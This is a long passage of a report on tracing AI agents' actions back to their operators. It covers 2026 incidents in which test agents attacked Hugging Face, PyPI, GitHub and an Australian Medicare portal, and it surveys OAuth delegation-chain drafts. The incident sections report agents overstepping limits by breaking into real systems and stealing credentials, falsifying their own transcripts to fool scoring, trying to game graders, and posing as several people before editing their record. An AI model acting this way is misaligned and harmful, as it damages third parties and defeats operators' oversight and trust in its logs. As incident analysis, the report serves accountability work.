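To link a message to its author, the researchers looked for the action that had written it. Many messages were long strings of capital letters, abbreviations and task numbers, so the same text was unlikely to appear in two runs by chance. The transcripts the researchers received had no times for individual actions, but they could match messages by their text instead. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the researchers used these to check their own estimates for the rest.

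The researchers found most of the transcripts through a text search for the name of the board. Because this search could miss agents with incomplete records, they also drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board, excluding files, and tried to find each one in the transcripts. From this they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had short gaps, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90 percent of the activity.

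The agents' names also helped, but they were weaker evidence. Agents chose their own names on the board, often based on their tasks. Two agents with the same task called themselves PHASEONE10841 and PHASEONE followed by another number, which OpenAI withheld. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a larger project and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. An agent could sign with another's name, so a signature needed support from a transcript.

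#### How far to trust the transcripts

Some agents had tampered with their transcripts, which investigators would later need. They wrongly believed that the test's scoring software would read the transcripts and reject any solution that broke the rules, so a group of them developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain actions falsified this way.

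The cases the researchers noticed were all small, obvious experiments, such as a command that should have printed one word but printed another. Setting up the deception also left visible traces in the transcript. The finding therefore casts little doubt on the overall counts, but it shows that an operator cannot assume its transcripts are accurate once an agent controls the system that runs its commands. The operator could compare the transcripts with a separate log that the agent cannot reach.

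Other gaps arose because resetting a test environment erased the agent's recent history but left its messages on the board, and because some agents exchanged files through outside services. The copy of the board dates from 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory, so they could have altered the board before it was copied. The researchers found attempts to change or delete messages but none that succeeded.

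The researchers also depended on OpenAI, which set the period under investigation, supplied the data and could remove confidential details from the published report. The researchers say they disclose any removal that was important to their conclusions. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so AI agents did most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. The researchers caught several of the agents' mistakes and could not rule out deliberate deception. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore best read as good estimates.

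### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face had no transcripts. Its fullest account of the intrusion is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July.

Many of these actions were discovered through records from a computer that belonged to neither company. The agents had taken over a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running for another security test, and used it as a base. Hugging Face obtained some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while it was trying to stop the intrusion. It extracted a list of commands and test submissions from the logs, then compared the list with its own platform logs.

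The sandbox logs were valuable because they recorded the agents' side of the exchange. A platform log might show that a user had uploaded a dataset, while the sandbox log could show the command that sent it and what the agent did next. But Hugging Face owed these records as much to luck as to planning. If the agents had worked from a system that kept no logs, or if nobody had saved the logs before cutting off access, Hugging Face would have had to rely mainly on its own systems. The sandbox was also of little use for identifying the intruder. OpenAI notes that the sandbox's public entry point required no login, so even a complete list of visitors would have contained no account names.

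Hugging Face also needed AI to decode the logs, in which most of the agents' commands were in encrypted pieces. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the material because it looked like an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

A third body of evidence comes from the public Hugging Face repositories that the agents used to pass files to one another. A security firm's monitoring system copied two of these repositories. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the firm reports that it catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. The objects cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108. Outsiders can use them to check, to some extent, the companies' accounts of those hours, and the upload times could help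 to join the two sets of records. As with everything else the agents created on Hugging Face, it is easier to link the repositories to an account than to the agent that used it.

#### One agent or seven hundred

Hugging Face described the intruder mostly in the singular. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which reposts parts of the Hugging Face report, describes an agent that had to begin again in each new sandbox, but every time restored its tools and lines of communication and carried on.

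The victim could reasonably infer that one persistent agent was returning after each interruption, because the same tools, accounts and credentials kept reappearing. The transcripts suggest another explanation for at least some of this continuity. Hundreds of agents were sharing tools and credentials on the message board, so when one stopped, others could keep using them.

The difference matters for both clean-up and the historical record. If one agent is responsible, investigators can stop it and review its transcript, which might reveal everything it created. With about 700 agents, one transcript could show a repository being created, another the theft of the credential used to create it, and a third the repository's later use. Hugging Face could list what it found on its own systems, but it could not sort the items by agent.

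The two investigations also disagree about the agents' purpose. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. Many agents already knew how to produce the secret text that counted as an answer. Stolen test files fit both explanations, so logs of the theft could not have shown which was right.

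### Company, model and instance

The attribution to OpenAI is about as secure as such a finding can be. OpenAI has accepted it, three kinds of trace connect the two cases, and outside researchers have read transcripts in which agents plan and carry out the attack. But on 16 July, Hugging Face could not publicly name the company, even after analyzing more than 17,000 events. It had learned much more from them about what had happened than about who was responsible.

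Outsiders can sometimes identify the company behind an agent from the agent's behavior, though with less certainty. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, an independent researcher later linked suspicious activity from two hijacked Hugging Face accounts on 13 May to OpenAI's agents. Two other experts agreed, one because the activity closely matched the agents' known behavior. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used an exposed token that day to look for a biology file, but the researchers thought the activity went further than OpenAI had described. OpenAI did not reject the attribution and notified Hugging Face of the findings. Without the July incident for comparison, the activity would have pointed only to the owners of the two accounts.

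Hugging Face had no comparable way to identify the model. Most of the work came from an unreleased research model that only a few people at OpenAI used, so no outsider could have recognized its behavior. Hugging Face also couldn't have told it apart from GPT-5.6 Sol by the agents' methods, because one Sol agent repeated an attack that agents running the research model had already used, and another took a stolen credential from the message board.

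OpenAI's records distinguish the research model from Sol. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model drove about 95 percent of the agents in the attack and Sol about 5 percent, though they cannot exclude a small contribution from other models. This part of the attribution relies entirely on OpenAI. The company had withdrawn and encrypted the research model, so the researchers could not run it to check whether it behaved as the transcripts suggested.

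Some important steps were traced to individual agents. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and shared them. Early the next day, it uploaded the first dataset that exposed private files. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 became the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Matching these steps to OpenAI's own report takes care, because the report identifies individual agents only by their type of model. It appears to describe the same discovery of credentials, but puts the number at 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

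Identifying an instance does not establish on whose behalf it acted. OpenAI staff had started every run, which makes OpenAI both operator and principal, but their instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in a test program. Nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face. The immediate requests came from other agents. PHASEONE10841 had asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, and 38148c took up the search, probably after a further request from an agent called MARB051. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. A record of these requests can explain why an agent created something, but it is not a delegation chain, because the agents had no authority over Hugging Face to delegate.

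The evidence of which agent instance created which resource is weakest for the resources that OpenAI had to remove. Wijk and colleagues traced messages, and their study did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which included the creation of load balancers on 19 July. OpenAI attributes the 26 June user account to a single unnamed agent running the research model. For the 22 administrator accounts and six pods, OpenAI's description of the clean-up gives only the totals. The agents' transcripts may well contain the commands that created them, but someone would have to search for each account and pod separately. A command that used a forged token would be easier to find in the transcripts than in any log of the tokens Artifactory had issued.

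## Test agents on outside services in 2026

OpenAI's agents apparently failed to open accounts at Hugging Face, but agents in at least two other tests in 2026 did register accounts at outside services. The service records such an agent under whatever details it entered. The agent's operator did not issue those details, so the service's records contain no role, app or token that leads back to the operator.

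### What the email service would know

Dana's agent signed up for the email service with a company address, so anyone reading the service's records could at least identify her employer from the domain. Suppose the agent had instead opened a free mailbox under the name Maria Keller and signed up with that. The email service might then hold these details:

| Detail | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| Email address | The mailbox provider, which may also have only the invented name |
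| IP (network) address | The cloud provider or network the agent used, or an intermediary |
| Phone number, if the service requires one | A phone company, or a website that rents out numbers |
| Payment card, if the plan costs money | The bank, and through it the payer |

None of this includes Dana's name, her employer's name or run 4471, or shows that an agent filled in the form. A payment card is the best lead because banks normally check who their customers are, but a free plan may not require a card. To trace the other details, companies would have to search their own records, and they might refuse without a court order.

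Dana's employer could trace the account much more easily than the email service could. If the employer kept the agent's transcript, a search for the email service's name would turn up the sign-up, the mailbox and probably the password. But the employer has no reason to search until somebody complains, and the email service doesn't know whom to complain to.

### Accounts that agents registered

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes one such registration in detail. Anthropic was running a security test on its Claude Mythos 5 model with Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The agent decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, which required an account.

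The agent needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it needed a phone number to get an email address. It looked for a free number, then tried to obtain money for a paid one, and failed at both. It then found a free email provider it could use and registered at PyPI with the new address. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of these systems belonged to a security company. The agent took the company's credentials and used them to enter more of its systems.

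Sign-up checks may therefore make the accounts that agents do create harder to trace. An agent that fails one provider's check can move to a provider that asks for less information, and its account there will have fewer details attached.

The agent left behind a mailbox, a PyPI account, a package and a place it had set up to collect stolen data. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package, and Anthropic later sent PyPI information to help identify the activity. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention what happened to the mailbox. PyPI could see that a new account had uploaded malware, but only the transcript shows that the agent thought PyPI was part of an exercise.

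The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case in early August in which one agent posed as several people. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's intended limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

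In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, confirms that the agent created a GitHub account. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The project's page was then no longer a reliable record of what the agent had done, so AISI needed its own records of the run.

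The maintainer was dealing with what looked like several people but was actually one agent. Elsewhere in the same test, several agents shared an account. One agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing accounts and other things it had created, and later agents found and used them.

OpenAI (2026) adds in a statement of 4 August that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. That agent was almost certainly running Mythos 5, since AISI attributes all the other actions to that model. Tracing the token to the agent that left it would have led an investigator to the wrong agent and the wrong developer. The Sol agent also registered its own accounts with companies that provide internet addressing and connections, and briefly made a server in its test environment reachable from outside. OpenAI says the server's infrastructure was removed when the test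 ended, but doesn't mention the accounts.

### Access without a new account

In the other two incidents in Anthropic's statement, agents broke into companies' systems, but Anthropic does not report that they registered accounts. In one, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. They took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In the other, an internal research model got into one company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

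Google's case is similar, though the company confirmed it only to the press. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials found in public repositories in the other two. Neither Google nor Irregular reported that Gemini had created a new account. The victims' logs would probably show only the owners of the password and credentials.

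The agent that reached an Australian government website used no account. OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email OpenAI later sent to Services Australia, which runs Medicare. According to the email, the agent needed no private account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

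That file is the only resource the agent is known to have created there. The two sides' accounts differ slightly on this point. In the AI Incident Database's summary of the Australian officials' version, the agent wrote "files" to an internal server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had established lasting access. The server's log would probably list the portal's software as the creator of the test file, since the agent had no account there.

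TechRadar also reports that OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key for a health reporting system in Victoria and retrieved configuration details and survey statistics. As with the tokens at Hugging Face, a log could at best identify the key, not the agent that used it.

### How long attribution took

In all four disclosures, the organization that ran the agents or the test environment made the link to the affected party:

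| Case | Date of the action | When the operator knew | When the affected party heard | Who made the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July, though one company was still out of reach on 30 July | Anthropic, from transcripts |
| AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | GitHub before AISI published in early August | AISI, from network monitoring and run records |
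| Google's test | May | Late July | Date not published | Irregular, which told Google |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | OpenAI, from a review of past runs |

AISI was fastest because its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Tor would have hidden AISI's network address from GitHub, but AISI could easily spot the unusual traffic. The team stopped the runs within about an hour.

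The others had the necessary records for weeks or months before looking at them. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It examined 141,006 runs and found all three incidents by the next day. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the test environment was connected to the internet. On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident involving OpenAI's models, and it told Google around the same time. Google's May incident therefore seems to have come to light because of Anthropic's review, which OpenAI's disclosure had prompted.

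OpenAI needed 54 days to document the Medicare incident and another 29 to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first and had since learned to report partial information sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for possible incidents. By then it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. Finding the important transcripts among billions of runs is evidently much harder than keeping them.

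An early warning can be wrong or incomplete, but evidence can be lost if the operator waits. If one of Anthropic's victims had relied on AWS's 90-day event history, on 27 July it could not have seen events from before 28 April. A short notice with a date and a network address would let the recipient save its logs while the operator kept investigating.

The notice also has to reach the right people. OpenAI sent its email to an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it about 35 hours later. According to Information Age, the staff confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

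### Could the affected parties have named the operator?

Most of the affected organisations had not noticed the agents' activity. The two companies that Anthropic reached by 30 July had not detected it. Kwon agreed that the Medicare incident "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the incident, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

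The portal may have made the agent's activity hard to notice. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived code from the website directed visitors to a part of the service that required no login. If the agent followed that code, some of its requests may have resembled ordinary use. But this would not explain the test file, since visitors to a statistics website don't normally create files on its server. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote on 25 September, so outsiders could not check which description was right.

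If Services Australia had noticed the requests, its best lead would have been the network address they came from. An address registered to OpenAI could have identified the company, but if the address belonged to a cloud provider, that provider would have had to identify its customer.

In the Irregular tests, anyone who traced the customer might have found Irregular instead of the AI developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a case in which a fictional target shared its name with a real company or website. None identifies the victim, so it isn't clear whether all three cases involved the same one. If they did, the victim's logs could contain break-ins by three developers' models from the same test environment, and the victim would need the testers' records to tell them apart.

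PyPI had more details, because its records would include the account and the email address used to register it. It could close the account and ask the mailbox provider for information, but those details could not have identified Anthropic unless the agent had left an obvious clue. The owners of the 15 systems that ran the package would first have had to ask PyPI about the account.

GitHub was probably best placed to link the invented identities, because it could compare when the accounts were opened, what they did and which client software they used. This might have shown that one person or program controlled them all, but not that AISI was running it. The maintainer rejected the code despite knowing even less about who had written it.

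The affected parties probably could not have identified the operator with confidence from their own records, except perhaps where an agent's requests came directly from the operator's network. They might have been able to if the agents had signed their requests with a key that identified the operator.

### Cases that nobody has disclosed

These incidents come from organizations that kept records of their agents and eventually searched them, so, as expected, the operator or tester made the link each time. A case in which the operator kept no transcripts and the victim noticed nothing would not be on the list. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 also don't indicate how often agents register accounts in ordinary use, because the institute had removed safeguards and some of its tasks were set up incorrectly, which may have pushed agents toward unusual solutions.

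Companies with good records don't always publish what they find, either. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins after The Wall Street Journal reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. OpenAI did not confirm that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters had written about it (Fortune, 2026). Some OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. The ETV Bharat article also notes that Anthropic has reported a fourth incident since its July count.

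OpenAI responded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Australia may introduce one. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident, but it did not release the findings. One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents by a fixed deadline, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A deadline could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to tell Services Australia what it already knew. It would have done less to shorten the 54 days before that, and it would not help when an agent's operator keeps no logs and never learns that the agent opened an account.

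## OAuth tokens that carry a delegation chain between organizations

The email service received only a company address from Dana's agent, and the test agents of 2026 gave outside services even less information. A service could record much more if an agent presented a signed token from its operator that identified both the agent and its principal. OAuth has had fields for this since 2020, and newer drafts describe how to pass them between companies. But the fields that identify the agent are mostly optional, and they don't help once the agent has created a key that works without the token.

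In OAuth, a program called the client requests an access token from an authorization server, then presents the token to the service it wants to use, so it never needs the user's password. The authorization server sets what the token permits and how long it lasts. A company's login system can be an authorization server, and an outside service usually has its own. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short pieces of signed text containing named values called claims. Anyone with the server's public key can check that nobody has changed the claims since the server signed them.

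### Naming the agent in a token

Token exchange is an OAuth extension that lets a program trade its token for a new one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2020 as RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues). The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only Dana, so the service cannot tell the agent from Dana. With delegation, the token identifies Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor. To request delegation, the agent's platform sends the authorization server one token for Dana and one for the agent. If it sends only Dana's, the result is impersonation. Even if it sends both, the server may issue a token that omits the agent.

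Suppose the reporting agent hands the email sign-up to a subagent, and the company's login system issues the token below for the job. Its values are invented, and short labels replace the web addresses that real tokens normally contain.

```
{
  "iss": "example-co-login",
  "aud": "email-service-login",
  "jti": "grant-5e81",
  "iat": 1772442520,
  "exp": 1772442580,
  "sub": "dana",
  "client_id": "report-agents",
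  "scope": "accounts.create keys.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "signup-helper-4471",
    "act": {
      "sub": "report-agent/run-4471"
    }
  }
}
```

| Claim | Meaning in this token |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, here the company's login system |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the only server that should accept the token |
| `jti` | An ID for the token itself |
| `iat`, `exp` | When the server issued the token (09:08:40 on 2 March) and when it expires (a minute later) |
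| `sub` | The subject, Dana, who is the principal |
| `client_id` | The software that the company registered as an OAuth client |
| `scope` | What the token permits |
| `act` | The current actor, which is the subagent |
| `act` inside `act` | An earlier actor, which is the reporting agent |

An investigator who found these claims in the email service's log could trace the new account to run 4471 and to Dana without asking anyone. The claims include the run number only because Dana's employer put it in the agents' names. The standard does not require an identifier for each running copy of an agent.

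When a service decides whether to allow a request, it may consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the company's server had listed run 4417 by mistake, the sign-up would still have succeeded, and nobody would have had reason to notice the error. Actor entries also contain no times, because the standard limits them to claims that identify the actor, so the token shows that the reporting agent came before the subagent but not when the work was handed over.

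How complete the chain is also depends on the authorization server. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or checking the chain. For instance, if an agent exchanges its token twice, one server might list the agent twice and another only once. The paper proposes six profiles, which range from disclosing the whole chain to disclosing only the current actor.

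*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a shared way to use the actor claim across different types of OAuth token. Someone reading a token later might mistake `client_id` for the agent, but it identifies a software registration that many running copies could share. The profile keeps the registered client, the principal and the actor in separate claims, and adds an entity-type field that could let a service distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary program.

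### From the employer to the email service

The email service has its own authorization server and no reason to accept a token just because Dana's employer signed it. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how a client can cross this boundary. In Dana's case, it would work as follows:

1. The subagent finds the address of the email service's authorization server.
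2. It sends the token it already holds to its employer's authorization server, and asks for a grant addressed to the email service.
3. The employer's server checks the request, then signs and returns the grant. The token printed above could be such a grant.
4. The subagent presents the grant to the email service's authorization server.
5. That server checks the signature with the employer's public key, confirms that the grant is addressed to it, and works out who Dana is. It then issues an access token of its own.
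6. The subagent uses the access token to set up the sending account and create an API key for the script.

The fifth step works only if the email service already trusts the employer's key. The service must also refuse the request if it cannot identify the subject, so the grant must identify Dana in some way. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give no matching rule for the actor. Their decoded sample grant contains the issuer, the user, the audience and two timestamps, but no agent. Either authorization server may also add, change or remove claims.

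*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) is a more specific draft that builds on this one. It covers the common case in which a company's employees already sign in to an outside service through the company's login provider. The service can then rely on the same provider to vouch for requests from programs.

In an ordinary OAuth connection between two applications, the company's login provider takes no part and has no record of the connection. Under the newer scheme, the provider issues every grant, which helps with attribution. If Dana's agent had obtained access this way, her employer would have had its own record that an agent had dealt with the email service, and an investigator would have known whom to ask for logs.

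The draft by Parecki and colleagues requires each grant to include a unique ID, a user and a client ID, but the actor is optional. A program may send a token for the agent with its request, but the draft has no rules for checking that token or for deciding whether the agent should appear in the grant. Two companies could therefore follow the draft without ever exchanging an agent's name.

| Identifier | In the grant the employer signs | After the email service accepts the grant |
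|---|---|---|
| The employer | Yes, as issuer | Known, because the service used the employer's key |
| Dana | Yes | Yes, possibly under a different name |
| The registered software | Required in the identity-assertion draft | Yes, under an ID the service recognizes |
| The subagent | Optional | Only if the service keeps it |
| The reporting agent and its run | Optional | Only if the service keeps it |
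| The grant's own ID | Required in the identity-assertion draft | Only if the service saves it |

A careful email service could copy all of this into the creation event for the API key:

```
time          2026-03-02T09:08:52Z
event         api_key.create
key_id        key-20c7
account       acct-58213
issuer        example-co-login
subject       dana
client        report-agents
actor         signup-helper-4471
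prior_actor   report-agent/run-4471
grant_id      grant-5e81
```

This is stronger evidence than a sign-up address because the employer's signature covers the names. It doesn't prove that the employer's server recorded the right run. It also doesn't prove that the subagent made the request, because most access tokens today work for anyone who holds them, as Schwenkschuster and colleagues acknowledge.

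The grant ID on the last line may be the most useful part. If both companies save it, either can ask the other about that exact grant, much as two AWS customers can compare a shared event ID. Even if a service logged only the issuer and the grant ID, an investigator could find the rest in the employer's records. But the drafts define requests and tokens, and let each service decide what to log.

### Identity inside each company

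Before the employer's server can name an agent in a token, it must identify the program making the request. SPIFFE, the open standard behind Google Cloud's agent identifiers, can support this by giving a running program a certificate or a signed token, which the program could present as its actor token. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes a rival protocol, reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) adds that SPIFFE identifies the machine or container a program runs in, not the model.

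Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is an IETF working group on identities for programs that work across several systems and organizations. Agents have prompted several related proposals. One draft that Prakash reviews would put the identities of an agent and its owner in a single credential, but it covers only those two parties, not a chain of subagents. Another combines WIMSE, SPIFFE and OAuth into one model, but according to Prakash its authorization section was still a placeholder.

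Transaction tokens carry details of a request from one program to the next after it has entered a company. The email service's web server may call separate programs for accounts, billing and logging, and the names in the original token can get lost between them. A draft version for agents adds fields for the actor and the principal, so the program that writes the creation event could receive both. Prakash notes that these tokens work only within a single organization. The email service would use them for the internal steps that the employer's grant doesn't cover.

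### Where the chain ends

A service can accept a grant with a full chain and still write a log entry that doesn't mention the agent. When the email service's authorization server receives the grant, it matches `dana` to a local account, which it may create on the spot if its policy allows. The program that creates API keys never sees the grant. It trusts only the access token from its own authorization server, and if that token contains just the local account, the log entry will too:

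```
time      2026-03-02T09:08:52Z
event     api_key.create
key_id    key-20c7
account   acct-58213
```

An investigator reading this entry would probably conclude that Dana created the key herself. The authorization server may have logged the grant separately, but someone would have to match the two entries by time, as with the two deploy keys on GitHub. A company may also leave names out on purpose. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a bank that removes a customer's account type before sending a grant to a payment company, which needs only the transaction limit. Dana's employer could remove the names of its agents for the same reason.

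The chain also ends at any resource that has its own long-lived key, as it did with the access key on AWS. The script's weekly requests use `key-20c7` and carry no token, so an investigator can recover the chain only if the service recorded it in the key's creation event and kept that event.

The chaining draft addresses a similar danger within OAuth. It advises that the second company's server not issue refresh tokens, which a client can use to renew its access, partly because the client could then keep getting in after the user's session at the first company had ended. An API key can also outlast that session, but the advice doesn't cover API keys because an agent creates them through the service's ordinary functions.

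Dana's employer could avoid the API key by having the script request a new grant each week. Parecki and colleagues allow the company's login provider to accept a refresh token from the client, so Dana wouldn't need to sign in every Monday. The script would still hold a long-lived secret, but the employer would have issued it, could revoke it, and would have a record of each renewal. For services that offer only API keys, the next best option is to store the grant's ID permanently with the key.

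### Companies with no agreement

Both drafts assume that the email service already trusts Dana's employer or its login provider. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that this assumption fails for agents in general, because an agent may choose a service at run time that its operator has never dealt with. If agents from many companies use many services, the companies cannot set up an agreement with every service beforehand, and they won't all share a login provider.

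Reece divides the problem into two parts. The service first has to obtain the unknown company's public key. Technology can solve this part if every company publishes its key somewhere generally available. The service must then establish that the key belongs to the company named as its owner. No protocol can do this entirely by itself, because at some point somebody has to connect the key to a real organization. Once a service has made that connection, it can recognize the same company on later visits, even after the company changes its keys.

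The draft sets out ten requirements for a solution. Several would help an investigator:

- A service can check that no agent along the chain has changed the principal's identity.
- It can also confirm that each agent passed on no more authority than it had.
- The agent proves that it controls the key tied to its credential, so a stolen copy is useless.
- Each organization keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and investigators can combine them into one account of what happened.

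Reece thinks token exchange guarantees neither of the first two to an arbitrary outside service. A solution "must" meet most of the requirements but only "should" meet the one for records. A separate proposal, AUDIT, deals with joining records.

Reece also wants services to verify an agent's authority without contacting its company each time, because such calls cause delays and reveal where the agent is being used. This could make tracing harder, since investigators can use that information. Parecki and colleagues' scheme gives Dana's employer a record whenever the agent needs a new grant, but if the agent can show a credential to any service without further contact, the employer may never learn that the email service exists.

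How much Reece's objection matters depends on which services agents use. A company with 200 approved business applications probably already has a sign-in arrangement with many of them, and the identity-assertion draft suits these well. A shared intermediary can cover more services, as Stripe does by vouching for the customer in Cloudflare's arrangement. The hard cases are services where anyone can sign up without saying who they are, such as the free email provider that the Mythos 5 agent found. Solving Reece's problem would let such a provider check an agent's credentials but would not make the agent present any.

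Reece points out that an agent that also has a person's password or login session could present a valid delegation chain for one request and use the person's login for the next. Verifying the chain therefore confirms what the agent presented, but not that it had no other means of access. Services could refuse agents that use a person's login, but they would first have to recognize that an agent was using it.

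Little of this exists in a form outsiders can examine. Reece reports two other developers' implementations, EMILIA and OASNT, but the developers' reports cover only one requirement, that a person approve certain actions at the time they are taken. Neither implementation could carry that requirement within the delegated authority itself. Reece also has an implementation that covers all ten requirements, but the draft gives no details or test results.

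### Research designs

South and colleagues proposed the authenticated delegation framework in 2025. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes proposals of this type as linking users, agents and permissions through identity protocols. According to the survey, the resulting records support decisions about access, but the services still have to enforce the limits. Its description includes no measurements. For Dana's employer, such a design would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as the IETF drafts, because the email service would have to accept the credentials and save them.

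Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) changes who writes the chain. In token exchange, an authorization server lists the agents and signs the list. In AIP, each agent adds a signed block to the token:

1. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers.
2. Each agent that delegates work adds a block with both agents' identities, the purpose of the handover and any tighter limits.
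3. The agent that finishes the work may add a block with its cost and a hash of the result.

In Dana's case, the reporting agent would sign a block naming the subagent. The subagent could not replace that block with a different history, because the signatures would no longer match. This is better evidence than a nested actor claim, which depends entirely on the authorization server. Token exchange can record the original chain but doesn't have to, so Prakash overstates the contrast in writing that it leaves no record.

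Prakash built AIP in Python and Rust and tested it. Checking a single-step token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each handover added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In a working system of several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086 percent of the total time. It rejected all 600 attempted attacks in six categories.

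These results are good evidence that signed chains are fast enough for everyday use. They are weaker evidence of security, because the evaluation tested only some categories of attack. They also don't show whether investigators at two unconnected companies could trace a resource months later. An AIP token wouldn't solve Dana's two problems either. The email service could check the token but log only a local account, and the API key would work without the token. The final block could help if the subagent included a hash of the response that created the key, but that block is optional.

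AIP uses a short-lived subagent's public key as its identifier. A service can check this identifier without looking anything up, but an investigator can't tell from the key alone who runs the agent. To find out, the investigator must follow the chain back to a block signed by someone identifiable. AIP's other type of identifier is tied to an internet domain, which makes the operator easier to identify when the domain belongs to a known company.

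Ramil and colleagues start from decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which an agent's owner can create from a public key without going through a central registry. A DID points to a document containing the agent's keys, and other parties can issue signed statements (verifiable credentials) about the agent. The framework combines the DID with a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's behavior, and a time-limited delegation that ties the agent to a responsible person.

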